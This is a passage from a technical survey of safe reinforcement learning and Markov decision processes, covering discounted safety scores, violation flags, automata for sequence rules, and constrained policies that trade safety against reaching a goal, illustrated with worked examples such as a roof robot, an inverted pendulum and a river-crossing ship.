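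where γ^τ counts as 0 if τ is infinite. A run that stays in C forever adds 1 to this average, just as it does to the safety probability. A run that leaves C should add 0, but it adds 1 − γ^τ, which is close to 1 if the violation comes late. The score is therefore never too low. As γ tends to 1, γ^τ tends to 1 for every finite τ, and the excess disappears.

*Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (Li, Tang and Azizan, 2026) interprets the score S(γ) as a probability. If a run stops after each step with probability 1 − γ, whatever the system is doing, then S(γ) is the probability that it stops before any violation. With γ = 0.99, the run stops after 99 further steps on average.

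The table compares a system that has a 1 percent chance of a violation at every step with the robot with good brakes that starts on square 1 of the roof and always drives inward.

| γ | Score with a 1% risk per step | Score of the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.808 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.785 |
| 0.999 | 0.09 | 0.783 |
| 0.9999 | 0.01 | 0.783 |
| Safety probability | 0 | 0.783 |

At γ = 0.99, the first system is about as likely to stop as to violate the constraint at each step, so its score is about one half, even though it is certain to violate the constraint eventually. The robot's score is nearly right because its falls happen early. In general, the score exceeds the probability of staying safe forever by at most 1 − γ times the bias, which is the probability of a violation times the average step at which violations happen. The robot's bias is 0.26, so at γ = 0.99 its score is too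 high by at most 0.0026.

A threshold on the score therefore limits risk only over a period of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. With γ = 0.99, a system with a steady risk of one in 1,900 per step scores 0.95, but its probability of staying safe forever is zero. A score of exactly 1 is the exception, because it requires τ to be infinite with probability one. In exact arithmetic, K(1) is therefore the set of states with a best score of 1, whatever the discount factor.

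The discounted score can also be more useful than the safety probability. If the brakes at the wall slip once in a thousand steps, every policy has a safety probability of zero, but their discounted scores can still differ. With γ = 0.9999, a robot that starts at the wall and always drives inward scores 0.82, while one that holds on square 2 scores 0.10.

### How close to 1 must γ be?

The machine from the earlier example can keep running, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a violation at each step, or shut down, which makes it safe forever with probability 0.95. At γ = 0.9, running scores 0.99 and shutting down scores 0.955, so running until the machine fails ranks higher under the discounted criterion. Shutting down ranks higher once γ exceeds about 0.981. At γ = 0.99, for example, it scores 0.95 and running scores 0.91.

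Every finite MDP has a threshold for the discount factor γ above which every policy with the best discounted reward also has the best long-run average reward. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, call this threshold the Blackwell discount factor. A stationary policy's discounted reward is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the rewards of two policies are either equal for every γ or equal at only finitely many values. A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic stationary policies, so their ranking stops changing above some γ.

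Finding the threshold is harder. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that the better of two policies can switch any number of times as γ rises. So a designer who raises γ a little and gets the same policy can't conclude that γ is high enough.

They also give a formula for a γ that is always sufficient, based on the number of states, the size of the rewards and the precision of the probabilities. For the machine, which has three states and probabilities in thousandths, the formula requires γ to be within about 4 × 10⁻¹²² of 1, although 0.982 is enough. Linear programming can still handle such values in polynomial time, because the number of digits in γ grows only polynomially with the size of the model. Methods that repeat a one-step calculation would take far too long.

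Even above the threshold, the discounted score can differ from the safety probability, although the policy is correct. At γ = 0.99 the machine shuts down, as it should, but its score is 0.9505 and its safety probability is 0.95.

The threshold also depends on the transition probabilities. If running carried a risk of one in a million per step, γ would have to exceed 0.99998. For any fixed γ below 1, a small enough risk makes running look better than shutting down. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves a more general result for reaching a goal. Suppose one action reaches the goal at once but sometimes fails, while another always reaches it after a very long wait. Discounting can make the unreliable action look better. The paper shows that no choice of discount factor and rewards prevents this for all transition probabilities,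 even if the rewards depend on the whole history, and notes that the proof is easy to adapt to safety.

Alur and colleagues also show that long-run averages avoid the problem if the rewards can depend on whether a violation has already happened. In any one model, discounting can still come as close to the right answer as the designer likes. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) uses this for systems whose state the controller can't fully observe, with a single penalty of 1 for a violation and a discount factor close to 1.

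Discounted scores give little weight to late violations, which also makes them less sensitive to small modelling errors. If a machine's risk per step is one in a million instead of zero, its probability of staying safe forever falls from 1 to 0, but its score at γ = 0.999 falls only to 0.999. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) gives this insensitivity as the reason an algorithm can learn discounted versions of such requirements from samples without knowing the transition probabilities in advance.

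### One solution from any starting guess

Discounting also removes the false solutions of the safety equations. In the four-state example, the undiscounted equations allowed any value at the safe state s. With discounting, the equation for an admissible state is

v(x) = (1 − γ) + γ · (expected v at the next state, under the best action),

and inadmissible states have value 0. At s, which the system never leaves, this gives v = (1 − γ) + γv, so v must be 1. The other values then follow. With γ = 0.99, they are 0.675 at x₁ and 0.344 at x₂, against safety probabilities of 0.667 and 0.333.

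Each pass of the calculation multiplies the largest difference between two guesses by at most γ. This makes the calculation a contraction, so it converges to these values from any starting guess, including zero everywhere. Li and colleagues prove this for their score and use it to train a neural network that estimates safety. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that temporal difference learning, which updates its estimates from observed transitions, needs a contraction to guarantee that it converges to the right solution.

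The guarantee weakens as γ approaches 1. Reducing an initial error by a factor of 100 can take about 460 passes at γ = 0.99 and 4,600 at γ = 0.999. If one pass changes no value by more than 0.0001, the values are within 0.01 of the solution at γ = 0.99, but only within 0.1 at γ = 0.999. At γ = 1 there is no guarantee, and the result can again depend on the starting values.

### Discounting when the system can return

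If violations are not absorbing, a policy still earns discounted reward after it returns to safe states from a violation. This is why discounting ranked action A, the drive across the lower roof, above action B, the hoist, for γ above 0.9. With γ = 0.99, A scores 0.990 and B scores 0.901. Making violations absorbing lowers A's score to 0.01 and leaves B's at 0.901.

Raising γ brings the score closer to the safety probability in the modified model, but it can move the score further away in the original model. There, one step outside C lowers the score by at most 1 − γ, which shrinks as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.999, A scores 0.999, although its safety probability is zero.

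### The worst discounted margin

A designer can also leave the transitions unchanged and record excursions by scoring each trajectory on its worst moment instead of its sum of rewards. Hamilton-Jacobi methods do this, using the lowest signed distance from the failure set as the score. *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) adds discounting to get a contraction.

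Let l(x) be the margin at state x: positive inside the admissible set, negative outside, and clipped to lie between −L and L. Simply multiplying the margins by γᵏ wouldn't work, because it would shrink a comfortable late margin toward zero and make it look like a near miss. Akametalu and colleagues instead discount the shortfall from the best possible margin, L − l(x). The score of a trajectory is

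L − (the largest value of γᵏ · (L − l(xₖ)) over all steps k),

and a score of zero or less means that the trajectory is unsafe.

The drone's successive distances from the failure set were 0.5, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.6 metres, so with L = 1 its shortfalls are 0.5, 0.8, 1.1 and 0.4. With γ = 0.99, the largest discounted shortfall is 1.1 × 0.99² = 1.078, so the score is −0.078 and the trajectory is unsafe. The drone's later return cannot raise the score. But with γ = 0.9, the largest discounted shortfall is 1.1 × 0.9² = 0.891, so the score is 0.109 and the method classifies the trajectory as safe even though the drone entered the failure set.

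In continuous time, Akametalu and colleagues use a discount rate λ, with γ = exp(−λΔt) for a time step Δt. An excursion at time t makes the score zero or less only if its depth is at least

L · (exp(λt) − 1).

The clipped depth can't exceed L, so this method misses every violation after time 0.69/λ, however severe. With λ = 0.3 per second, the cutoff is 2.3 seconds.

Discounting can only raise the score, so the computed safe set contains every safe state and possibly some unsafe ones. Akametalu and colleagues also show how to get a conservative set. If the closest approach to the failure set always happens by a known time T, the designer can require a score above L(1 − exp(−λT)) instead of above zero. In their double-integrator test, with T = 2, this cutoff is 0.18L for λ = 0.1 and 0.33L for λ = 0.2. The lower rate gave tighter estimates for both the original and the conservative set.

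Any constant below −L satisfies the undiscounted equation, so it has many false solutions. In the same test, the undiscounted calculation failed when started from zero everywhere. With λ = 0.1, the discounted calculation came within 0.0003 of the solution found from the usual starting values.

The freedom to choose the starting guess can save time, because a solution on a coarse grid can serve as the guess on a finer one. On the double integrator's 160 × 160 grid, this cut the running time from 1.11 seconds to 0.24, including the coarse calculation. But in a pursuit game with three state variables, on an 80 × 80 × 80 grid, the time barely fell, from 352 seconds to 351.

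A later equation, by Fisac and colleagues, mixes the present margin with the worst margin ahead. *λ-Reachability* (2026) describes it with the opposite sign convention. In the convention used here, it is

V(x) = (1 − γ) · l(x) + γ · min{l(x), V(next state)}.

If the drone stays at its last position, this equation scores the trajectory −0.013 at γ = 0.9, which correctly marks it as unsafe, but 0.068 at γ = 0.8, which fails to mark it as unsafe. The equation defines a contraction when γ is below 1, and designers can raise γ toward 1 during training to reduce the error.

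### Discount rates and the pendulum

In their follow-up paper, Omidi and colleagues again compared the minimum discounted reward method with their linear program on the inverted pendulum. Akametalu and colleagues ask whether a controller can withstand the worst disturbances, while the linear program computes a probability. But in a finite model, being safe with probability one means withstanding every disturbance that can occur, so the two methods can be compared fairly on K(1).

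The time step was 0.1 seconds. The third column applies the depth formula above.

| Discount rate λ | γ per step | Depth needed to count after one second | Computed safe set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Closest to K(1) |
| 0.1 | 0.990 | 0.11L | Slightly larger than K(1) |
| 0.2 | 0.980 | 0.22L | Slightly larger than K(1) |
| 0.3 | 0.970 | 0.35L | More clearly larger than K(1) |

The method was therefore most accurate without discounting, where it has no contraction guarantee. At the other discount rates, it classified some states outside K(1) as safe. From each of these states, every policy in the finite model has a positive probability of eventually taking the pendulum out of C.

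The designer can't tell from the discounted margin how large this probability is. A violation could be very unlikely or certain. A designer who needs only a 99 percent chance of staying safe can use the linear program's gain to decide which of the extra states to accept.

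## What if the system keeps running after a violation?

Making violations absorbing gives the correct safety probability but discards everything that happens afterward. On the real roof, the ramp still leads back up after a fall. Suppose one controller always drives inward, and another does so only until its first fall, then holds on square 1 whenever it gets back there. Starting from square 1, both have a safety probability of 0.783, even though after a fall the first soon reaches the wall and the second falls again every 11 steps on average.

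The policy computed from the modified model is also incomplete. In that model, every action on square 0 leaves the robot there, so all actions tie and the solver may return any of them. If the real robot gets back to the roof, it still drives inward under this policy, but the policy can't change the robot's behavior based on the earlier fall.

### A flag instead of an absorbing state

Ávila and Junca study a controller that has to reach a target while keeping the probability of ever entering an avoided set below a limit. The system may carry on after entering that set. They leave the physical transitions alone and add a violation flag to the state, which is 0 until the first violation and 1 from then on. If Q(y | x, a) is the original probability of moving from x to y under action a, the enlarged model has these transitions:

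- From (x, 0), the system moves with probability Q(y | x, a) to (y, 0) if y is admissible, and to (y, 1) if it is not.
- From (x, 1), the system moves with probability Q(y | x, a) to (y, 1) for every y.

A run starts with flag 0 if its first state is admissible and flag 1 otherwise. The flag never affects where the system goes, so deleting it from a trajectory gives a trajectory of the original system with the same probability.

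The system can never leave the states where the flag is 1, so these states replace the absorbing states. If each step with flag 0 gives a reward of 1 and each step with flag 1 gives 0, the expected reward at step k is P(τ > k), as in the modified model, and the gain is again the safety probability. A robot that has fallen and come back up the ramp is in state (1, 1) instead of (1, 0). It moves as before but gets no reward for being on the roof.

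Adding the flag can up to double the number of states. The actual number is somewhat lower because an inadmissible state can never occur with flag 0, so the roof has seven possible combinations instead of eight. For the inverted pendulum, the flagged model needs 55,042 states, compared with 14,642 if all violations share one sink. Omidi and colleagues point out that the flag is necessary only if the controller may continue after a violation, so a designer who doesn't care what happens after the first violation can leave it out.

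### When remembering the violation helps

A small example by Ávila and Junca shows why a controller might need the flag. It has five states. State 4 is the target and state 5 is a dead end, and the system never leaves either. States 1 and 2 form the avoided set. From state 1 the system moves to state 3, and from state 2 the controller can move straight to the target. In state 3 it has a choice:

- The gamble leads to the target with probability q and to the dead end otherwise.
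- The detour leads to state 2, and from there to the target for certain.

The system is equally likely to start in any of the five states, and the probability of ever visiting the avoided set must not exceed 0.5. Runs that start in state 1 or 2 have already visited it, which accounts for 0.4 of this limit. The controller can use the remaining 0.1 to take the detour in half of the runs that start in state 3.

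A run that started in state 1 also passes through state 3. Taking the detour there does no further harm, because the run has already visited the avoided set. But a stationary policy on the original states must use the same probabilities whenever the system is in state 3, so it can take the detour only half the time, even in runs that have already broken the rule. A policy that can use the flag always takes the detour when the flag is 1 and takes it half the time when the flag is 0.

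Averaging over the five starting states gives the probabilities of reaching the target. The table also includes a model with absorbing violations, in which runs that enter state 1 or 2 never reach the target.

| | General formula | q = 0.1 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations absorbing | 0.2 + 0.2q | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Returns allowed, best stationary policy without the flag | 0.6 + 0.2q | 0.62 | 0.78 |
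| Returns allowed, best policy with the flag | 0.7 + 0.1q | 0.71 | 0.79 |

The flag helps most when the gamble has poor odds. Making violations absorbing would give a far lower figure, because it would count only the runs that reach the target without ever visiting the avoided set.

In this example a clock could replace the flag, because a run that starts in state 3 is there at step 0, while a run from state 1 arrives at step 1. In most systems, runs with and without a violation can be in the same state at the same time, so a clock isn't enough. Omidi and colleagues show that even the flag may not be enough memory when a controller trades safety against a goal, because the best policy may also need a random switch.

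### Lost incentive after the first violation

The same freedom can produce unwanted behavior. Ávila and Junca simulate an object crossing a 100-by-20 grid with scattered obstacles in a north-west wind. The object has three steering actions, and its target is part of the upper edge. From some squares, the wind makes a collision so likely that no policy can meet the limit, though there are fewer such squares when the limit is higher. In their 1,000 simulated trajectories, objects that have already hit an obstacle stop avoiding the others and head for the target.

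This behavior is optimal for the problem as they state it. Their reward is 1 at each step in the target, minus a penalty λ at each step with flag 1. The long-run average is then the probability of reaching the target minus λ times the probability of ever hitting an obstacle. Once the flag is 1, the penalty continues whatever the object does, so another collision adds nothing. (They also make the target impossible to leave, so collisions after arrival don't count.)

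This may be acceptable if the obstacles are buoys and any contact means the hull needs an inspection, but it clearly isn't if they are swimmers.

In their 2024 paper, Schmid and colleagues use an equivalent bit over a finite horizon, where 1 means "still safe". After a violation, only running costs still affect the choice of action, as with the vehicle that keeps driving through a restricted area. If there are no running costs or goals, all actions tie after a violation. A solver could then return the controller that holds at the ledge after its first fall, because it is as safe as any other up to that fall.

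Penalizing only the first violation can also encourage deliberate violations. Suppose a delivery robot's route passes 20 restricted areas, and driving around each one takes 10 seconds longer than driving through it. The penalty for the first violation is equivalent to 60 seconds. Driving through one area saves only 10 seconds, but driving through all 20 saves 200, so the robot will drive through all of them.

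### Restoring the incentive

One fix is to also penalize every later violating step. In the delivery example, suppose each crossing takes one step and each crossing after the first adds a penalty of 8 seconds. The penalties for driving through all 20 areas then total 60 + 19 × 8 = 212 seconds, which is more than the 200 seconds saved, so the robot no longer starts violating on purpose. But if someone pushes it into a restricted area, it will drive through all the others, because each further crossing saves 10 seconds and adds a penalty of only 8. The later penalty has to exceed 10 seconds to prevent this.

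The total charge is no longer a probability. If N is the number of violating steps, its expected value is

(first charge) × P(N ≥ 1) + (later charge) × E[number of violating steps after the first].

The flag still gives the exact safety probability of the resulting policy, but that policy may not be the safest one. Suppose again that one policy has a 0.1 probability of one bad step and another has a 0.01 probability of fifty. A charge of 1 for the first bad step and c for each later one gives expected charges of 0.1 and 0.01 + 0.49c. When c is above about 0.18, the first policy has the lower expected charge, even though it is ten times as likely to commit a violation. This is reasonable if the number of bad steps matters that much, but the designer then has to justify c as well as the safety level.

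A finite number of penalties does not affect a long-run average. In the grid simulation, penalizing each later collision would therefore have no effect, because the object eventually reaches the upper edge and stays there. The penalty does work if the objective is a total or discounted sum, or if the state records the collisions.

A counter provides such a record. It replaces the flag with the number of violating steps so far, up to some maximum m. The system can never return to a lower count, so the long-run share of time with a count of at least j is the probability of at least j violating steps, for each j up to m. For the two controllers on the roof, starting from square 1, the counter gives:

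| Number of falls | Always drives inward | Holds on square 1 after the first fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.783 | 0.783 |
| Exactly one | 0.170 | 0 |
| Two or more | 0.047 | 0.217 |

The row for no falls still gives the safety probability, and the other rows show how bad the remaining runs are. To choose between policies, the designer must still assign a value to each count, for example by giving a lower reward per step at higher counts.

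If the designer relaxes the requirement to "at most three violations", a controller that also minimizes time will use the permitted violations whenever they save time. The delivery robot would deliberately cross three restricted areas to save 30 seconds. Once the counter reaches its maximum, further violations again carry no penalty, so raising the maximum only delays the point at which the controller has no incentive to avoid them.

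The designer can also give the controller a separate recovery objective that applies when the flag becomes 1. For the robot on the roof, the objective could be to get off the lower roof as quickly as possible and then maximize the probability of not falling again. Under the best recovery policy, the robot drives up the ramp and then inward, and from square 1 it avoids a second fall with probability 0.783.

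If the controller's only aim before the first violation is to avoid it, the safety and recovery problems can be solved separately, because nothing the controller does after a violation can change the safety probability. The designer can compute the safest policy with absorbing violations, compute the recovery policy on the original model, and switch from one to the other at the first violation. Neither calculation needs the doubled state space. The safety probability is still exactly the probability of never having a violation, and the recovery figure applies only to runs in which one has occurred.

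This separation also has a drawback, because the controller ignores how hard recovery will be until a violation happens. It would choose a 1 percent chance of falling down a shaft over a 1.1 percent chance of sliding onto the lower roof, where it could drive back up. The recovery objective can break ties between equally safe actions. To give it more influence, the designer has to assign a weight to bad recoveries, and the overall objective then again mixes probability with damage.

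"Recovery" can also mean acting before a violation to prevent it. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, uses a recovery policy that takes over when a proposed action is too risky.

### Forbidden sequences of events

Some safety rules don't forbid any single state. Suppose a hospital robot that has been in the waste room must visit the wash station before it enters a ward. The robot may enter every room, but whether entering a ward is a violation depends on which rooms it visited earlier and in what order.

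The remedy is to extend the flag to a finite automaton, a device with a fixed number of internal states that updates its state each time it reads an event. Here the events are the rooms the robot enters, and three automaton states are enough:

| Present automaton state | Enters waste room | Enters wash station | Enters ward | Enters any other room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Contaminated | Clean | Clean | Clean |
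| Contaminated | Contaminated | Clean | Trap | Contaminated |
| Trap | Trap | Trap | Trap | Trap |

The robot ends in the clean state if it goes from the waste room through the corridor to the wash station, then back through the corridor to the ward. If it goes from the waste room through the corridor straight to the ward, it ends in the trap and can never leave.

Goodall and Belardinelli define such rules through their bad prefixes, which are the irreparable beginnings in Alpern and Schneider's definition of safety. If a finite automaton can recognize all of them, the rule is a regular safety property, and every bad prefix leads to a trap state. The designer then runs the automaton alongside the MDP. Write L(y) for the event that the automaton reads when the system enters state y, and Δ(q, L(y)) for the automaton's next state if its present state is q. The combined model moves

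from (x, q) to (y, Δ(q, L(y))) with probability Q(y | x, a).

The physical transitions are again unchanged. The probability of never breaking the rule is the probability of never reaching a trap state, which equals the long-run average reward when each step earns 1 outside the trap and 0 inside it. The violation flag is the simplest case, a two-state automaton whose only input is whether the current state is admissible. Schmid and colleagues use three values to record whether a run has reached a target safely, has failed, or has done neither yet.

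Goodall and Belardinelli note that policies without this memory may miss the required safety level or perform worse than necessary. For example, suppose the hospital robot is contaminated, stands in a corridor between the wash station and a ward, and has a delivery for the ward. If its policy depends only on the room and involves no chance, it can either go straight to the ward and break the rule or go back and forth between the corridor and the wash station forever. If it instead chooses the ward with probability 0.05 each time it is in the corridor, it breaks the rule in 5 percent of runs and washes 19 times on average before delivering. A robot that also tracks the automaton's state washes once, delivers, and never breaks the rule.

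The combined model contains up to one copy of each original state for every state of the automaton. Goodall and Belardinelli test two rules in *Seaquest*, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers with a limited supply of oxygen. One rule requires the submarine never to surface without a diver, run out of oxygen or be hit, and its automaton has 5 states. The other requires the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, and its automaton has 31 states because it has to count the steps.

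The second rule is a safety rule because it has a deadline. "Surface eventually" is a liveness property with no bad prefixes, so its automaton would have no trap. Some rules with bad prefixes need unlimited memory to check. For example, no finite automaton can check that a robot never takes more parcels out of a store than it has put in, unless the store has a fixed capacity.

A trap state causes the same loss of incentive as the flag. After the hospital robot enters a ward while contaminated, the automaton no longer records whether the robot has washed, so no later penalty or recovery objective can depend on washing. If the rule should still apply after a violation, the automaton must keep tracking "clean" and "contaminated" and store the violation flag separately, which takes four states instead of three.

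## How is safety traded against reaching a goal?

The safest policy can be useless. A ship that can anchor in shallow water avoids every accident by staying there, but it never reaches port. In their 2026 follow-up, Omidi and colleagues therefore give the controller a goal as well as a required safety probability δ. The controller should

maximize P(the system reaches the goal before any violation)

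subject to P(the system never commits a violation) ≥ δ.

The best policy for reaching a goal while meeting a safety requirement may need memory and a random choice. For safety alone, one deterministic stationary policy is best from every starting state. *Maximizing the Probability of Attaining a Target Prior to Extinction* (Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros, 2009) proves a similar result for the goal alone. Assuming that every run eventually ends in either the goal or a violation, a deterministic stationary policy gives the best chance of success. The paper's examples include aircraft that must arrive without colliding and investors who want to reach a target level of wealth without falling below a minimum.

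### Two absorbing sets and two gains

Omidi and colleagues assume that the system can leave neither the goal nor the inadmissible states. Every run then reaches the goal and stays there, enters the inadmissible states and stays there, or never reaches either. One reward is 1 at each step in the goal, and another is 1 at each step in C, which includes the goal. By the earlier argument that the gain equals the safety probability, the first reward's gain is the probability of reaching the goal before a violation, and the second's is the probability of never committing one. The second gain minus the first is the probability of staying safe without ever reaching the goal.

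If the system could leave the goal, a successful run might later lose its reward or commit a violation. Making the goal absorbing therefore assumes that the mission ends there. If a robot has to drive back across the roof after delivering a parcel, its goal should be "back at base with the parcel delivered".

If the system could leave the inadmissible states, it could reach the goal after a violation and still collect the reward. Ávila and Junca allow this, which is why they need the violation flag. Allowing it can change the best controller even when the safety requirement is the same. For example, the robot can reach the terrace by crossing the lower roof, which always violates the constraint, or by using a hoist that works with probability 0.9. If the terrace is the goal and δ is 0.8, the best controller in Omidi and colleagues' problem always uses the hoist and succeeds with probability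 0.9. In Ávila and Junca's problem, the best controller drives across the lower roof in one run out of nine, which uses up the permitted violation probability of 0.2 and raises the chance of reaching the terrace to 0.911.

### A system that may not try

Omidi and colleagues use a three-state example to show that a stationary policy can fail badly. The system starts in a waiting state and can move to a goal state or a violation state. At each step the controller can wait, which changes nothing, or try for the goal. An attempt has no effect with probability 0.9. Otherwise, it leads to a violation with probability β and to the goal with probability 1 − β. With β = 0.2, each attempt reaches the goal with probability 0.08 and causes a violation with probability 0.02.

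Suppose the required safety probability is 0.84, so at most 16 percent of runs may end in a violation. A stationary policy tries with some fixed probability q at each step. If q is above zero, the system eventually leaves the waiting state, and one exit in five is a violation. A smaller q delays the exit but leaves the violation probability at 0.2, which is too high. The only stationary policy that meets the requirement never tries, so it never reaches the goal.

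A controller with memory can do much better. It can randomize once, at the start, and either keep trying (with probability 0.8) or wait forever (with probability 0.2). The violation probability is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the probability of reaching the goal is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

| Policy | Reaches the goal | Commits a violation | Waits forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never try | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Try with any fixed probability per step | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
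| Decide once, trying with probability 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| Try at most 15 times, then wait | 0.635 | 0.159 | 0.206 |

The last row shows that a counter can nearly replace the random decision in this example. A Markov policy, which can depend on the time but not on the result of any earlier draw, can match the random decision exactly. It tries with probability 0.8 at step 0, about 0.58 at step 10 and 0.02 at step 50. The violation flag doesn't help, because it is always 0 while the system still has a choice.

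Using a stationary policy can eliminate almost all of the chance of reaching the goal. With β = 0.01, a system that keeps trying is safe with probability 0.99. If the required probability of safety is 0.9901, no stationary policy can try and still meet it, so the best one reaches the goal with probability 0. A controller that decides once whether to try, and does so with probability 0.99, meets the requirement and reaches the goal with probability 0.98.

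### From the linear program to a policy

A linear program still gives the best achievable probability. As in the dual program for safety alone, the unknowns are the long-run shares of time z(x, a) and the flows y(x, a). Let p₀(x) be the probability of starting in x. The program maximizes the total of z over the goal states, with no negative values and three conditions:

- Balance: Σ z(x, a) = Σ Q′(x | w, b) · z(w, b) for every state x
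- Arrival: Σ z(x, a) + Σ y(x, a) = p₀(x) + Σ Q′(x | w, b) · y(w, b) for every state x
- Safety: the total of z over C is at least δ

Only the safety condition is new. The sums on the left run over the actions a in state x, and those on the right run over all states w and actions b.

In the three-state example with δ = 0.84, the solution has z = 0.2 for waiting, 0.64 at the goal and 0.16 at the violation. We can set y = 8 for trying, the expected number of attempts, because 80 percent of runs keep trying and those make ten attempts on average.

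Turning these numbers into a policy is difficult. The usual method, also used for safety alone, uses y only where z is zero. This method is valid without a safety condition but can fail with one, as an example from Omidi and colleagues shows. In the example's waiting state, z is positive only for waiting, so the method produces a controller that never tries, although the program's optimum is 0.64. Ávila and Junca had earlier derived a linear program of the same form for their model with the violation flag, and they used this method to obtain their policy.

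Omidi and colleagues instead use a construction by Krass and Vrieze from *Achieving Target State-Action Frequencies in Multichain Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*. It combines two stationary policies. The early policy follows y wherever y is positive, and the late policy follows z wherever z is positive. The controller starts with the early policy. Each time it is in a state where z is positive, it switches to the late policy for good with probability

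z(x) / (z(x) + y(x)),

where z(x) and y(x) are totals over the actions in that state. One extra bit records whether the switch has happened.

In the example, the early policy tries and the late policy waits. Before each attempt, the controller switches to waiting with probability 0.2/8.2, or about 2.4 percent. Over a whole run, it switches before reaching either of the other states with probability 0.2, as required.

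The same construction becomes a stationary policy in a larger model if we add an action "give up" that leads to a new state where the system waits forever. The policy can then choose "give up" with probability 0.024 at each step, because the new state records the decision. This also explains an apparent conflict with an earlier theorem. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) proves that randomized stationary policies are enough when every objective is to reach some set of states. The theorem doesn't cover the original model, where the system can stay safe by waiting forever without reaching anything. It covers the larger model because staying safe there means reaching either the goal or the "given up" state.

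As δ varies, the best probability of reaching the goal traces a trade-off curve. In the three-state example, the best probability is 4 × (1 − δ) when δ is between 0.8 and 1, so each extra percentage point of safety lowers the chance of success by four points. In general, the curve consists of several straight pieces, because choosing randomly between two policies can achieve any point on the line between their results. The exact curve can take a long time to compute. Etessami and colleagues construct models with two reachability objectives in which the number of corners grows faster than any polynomial in the number of states, although an approximate curve can be computed in polynomial time.

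The starting state also matters more than it does for safety alone. The requirement applies to the average over the starting distribution, so a high safety probability from one start can offset a low one from another. If the robot on the roof is equally likely to start on square 3, where its best safety probability is 1, or on square 1, where it is 0.78, the average is 0.89. A requirement of 0.85 is then achievable even though square 1 isn't in K(0.85). A designer who wants the guarantee from every start must impose it on each one separately.

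### After the draw

The safety requirement in the three-state example holds only before the controller makes its random choice. If the controller decides at the start whether to try for the goal, the violation probability is 0.2 in runs where it tries and zero in the rest. The average is 0.16, as required, but the runs where it tries carry more risk than the requirement seems to allow.

The controller also has to remember the result of the draw. If it instead solves the problem again at every step with δ = 0.84 and makes a fresh draw, it tries with probability 0.8 at each step. This is one of the stationary policies that eventually commit a violation with probability 0.2, so the resulting behavior fails the requirement even though each plan meets it.

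Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) showed that constraints on expected long-run behavior can cause this kind of inconsistency even when the controller does not choose at random. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) reproduces his example. A system is equally likely to enter a group of states where it spends 20 percent of its time in bad states or to reach a state y, where the controller chooses between two options. One option earns $20 per step and puts the system in bad states 10 percent of the time. The other earns $10 per step. The expected share of time in bad states must not exceed 12.5 percent.

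A controller that started at y would choose the $20 option, since 10 percent is within the limit. But from the original start, that choice gives an average of 15 percent, which is over the limit, so the controller has to take the $10 option. It gives up half its earnings because of bad states it can no longer reach.

Chong and colleagues show that the original policy remains optimal at y if the limit there changes to 5 percent to account for the other branch. In the three-state example, by contrast, the policy after the draw is consistent with a looser requirement of 0.8 for the runs that try and a stricter one of 1 for the runs that wait. Chong and colleagues concede that making a limit depend on what might have happened is not entirely satisfactory.

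The constraint could apply to each run instead of to the average over runs. *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint* proves that if the long-run average cost must stay within its limit with probability one, a stationary policy can get as close to optimal as desired. But a per-run constraint is too strict when violations are absorbing. The long-run share of time in C is then either 0 or 1 on every run, so requiring at least 0.84 on each run rules out any chance of a violation, and the system could never attempt the goal.

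A less drastic rule would require the probability of staying safe from then on to be at least δ at every step before a violation. Trying at most 15 times satisfies this rule. The violation probability is 0.159 at the start and falls to 0.082 if ten attempts have had no effect. The policy built from the linear program comes close to satisfying it, because it spreads its draw over many steps. Its violation probability is 0.16 before each draw and 0.164 just after a decision to keep trying.

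This works because each attempt carries little risk. If a single attempt always ended in either the goal or a violation, with a 0.2 probability of a violation, no counter could reduce the risk in a run where the system tried. The designer would have to accept a random draw or give up the goal.

Whether the draw is acceptable depends on whom the requirement is meant to protect. Out of 1,000 independent ships, on average 800 would try, 640 would arrive and 160 would have an accident. An insurer who covers the whole fleet may accept that, but a passenger may not, especially if the operator knows the result of the draw before departure. With the draw, the controller chooses which runs bear the risk. In an ordinary run, risk changes because of the environment, as when the wet roof makes the robot slide from square 2 to square 1 and its safety probability drops from 0.98 to 0.78.

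The objection is stronger if the controller minimizes cost, since it may then choose actions that are likely to cause a violation when every safe action has a high cost. Schmid and colleagues call this behavior potentially "controversial" in their 2023 paper on finite horizons, where they prove that an optimal policy can be a random choice, made at the start, between at most two deterministic policies.

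In 2026, Schmid and colleagues gave a one-step example with two actions. One has zero cost but always violates the constraint, and the other has a cost of 1 and is safe half the time. If the required safety probability is 0.25, the policy with the lowest average cost picks each action half the time, so it deliberately violates the constraint in half of its runs. They propose minimizing the average cost of safe runs only. Always choosing the second action is then also optimal, and it doubles the safety probability to 0.5. In a simulated delivery task with a required success probability of 0.6, this change lowered the average cost of successful runs from 21.8 to 19.7. The cost of unsafe runs can increase, which is acceptable if that cost doesn't matter, as with the battery use of a robot that crashes.

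In Omidi and colleagues' problem, a run that ends in a violation earns nothing toward the goal, so the agent has no such reason to fail on purpose.

### A ship, an island and a port

Omidi and colleagues tested their policy on a version of Zermelo's navigation problem in which a ship sails down a river toward a port while a gusty wind pushes it back and toward one bank. Hitting a bank or the island in the middle of the river is a violation. The ship can anchor in a patch of shallow water before the island and stay there without risk.

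They divided the river into a grid with a spacing of 0.1 and solved the linear program for 12 values of δ between 0.65 and 0.95. The table gives the outcomes for three of those values.

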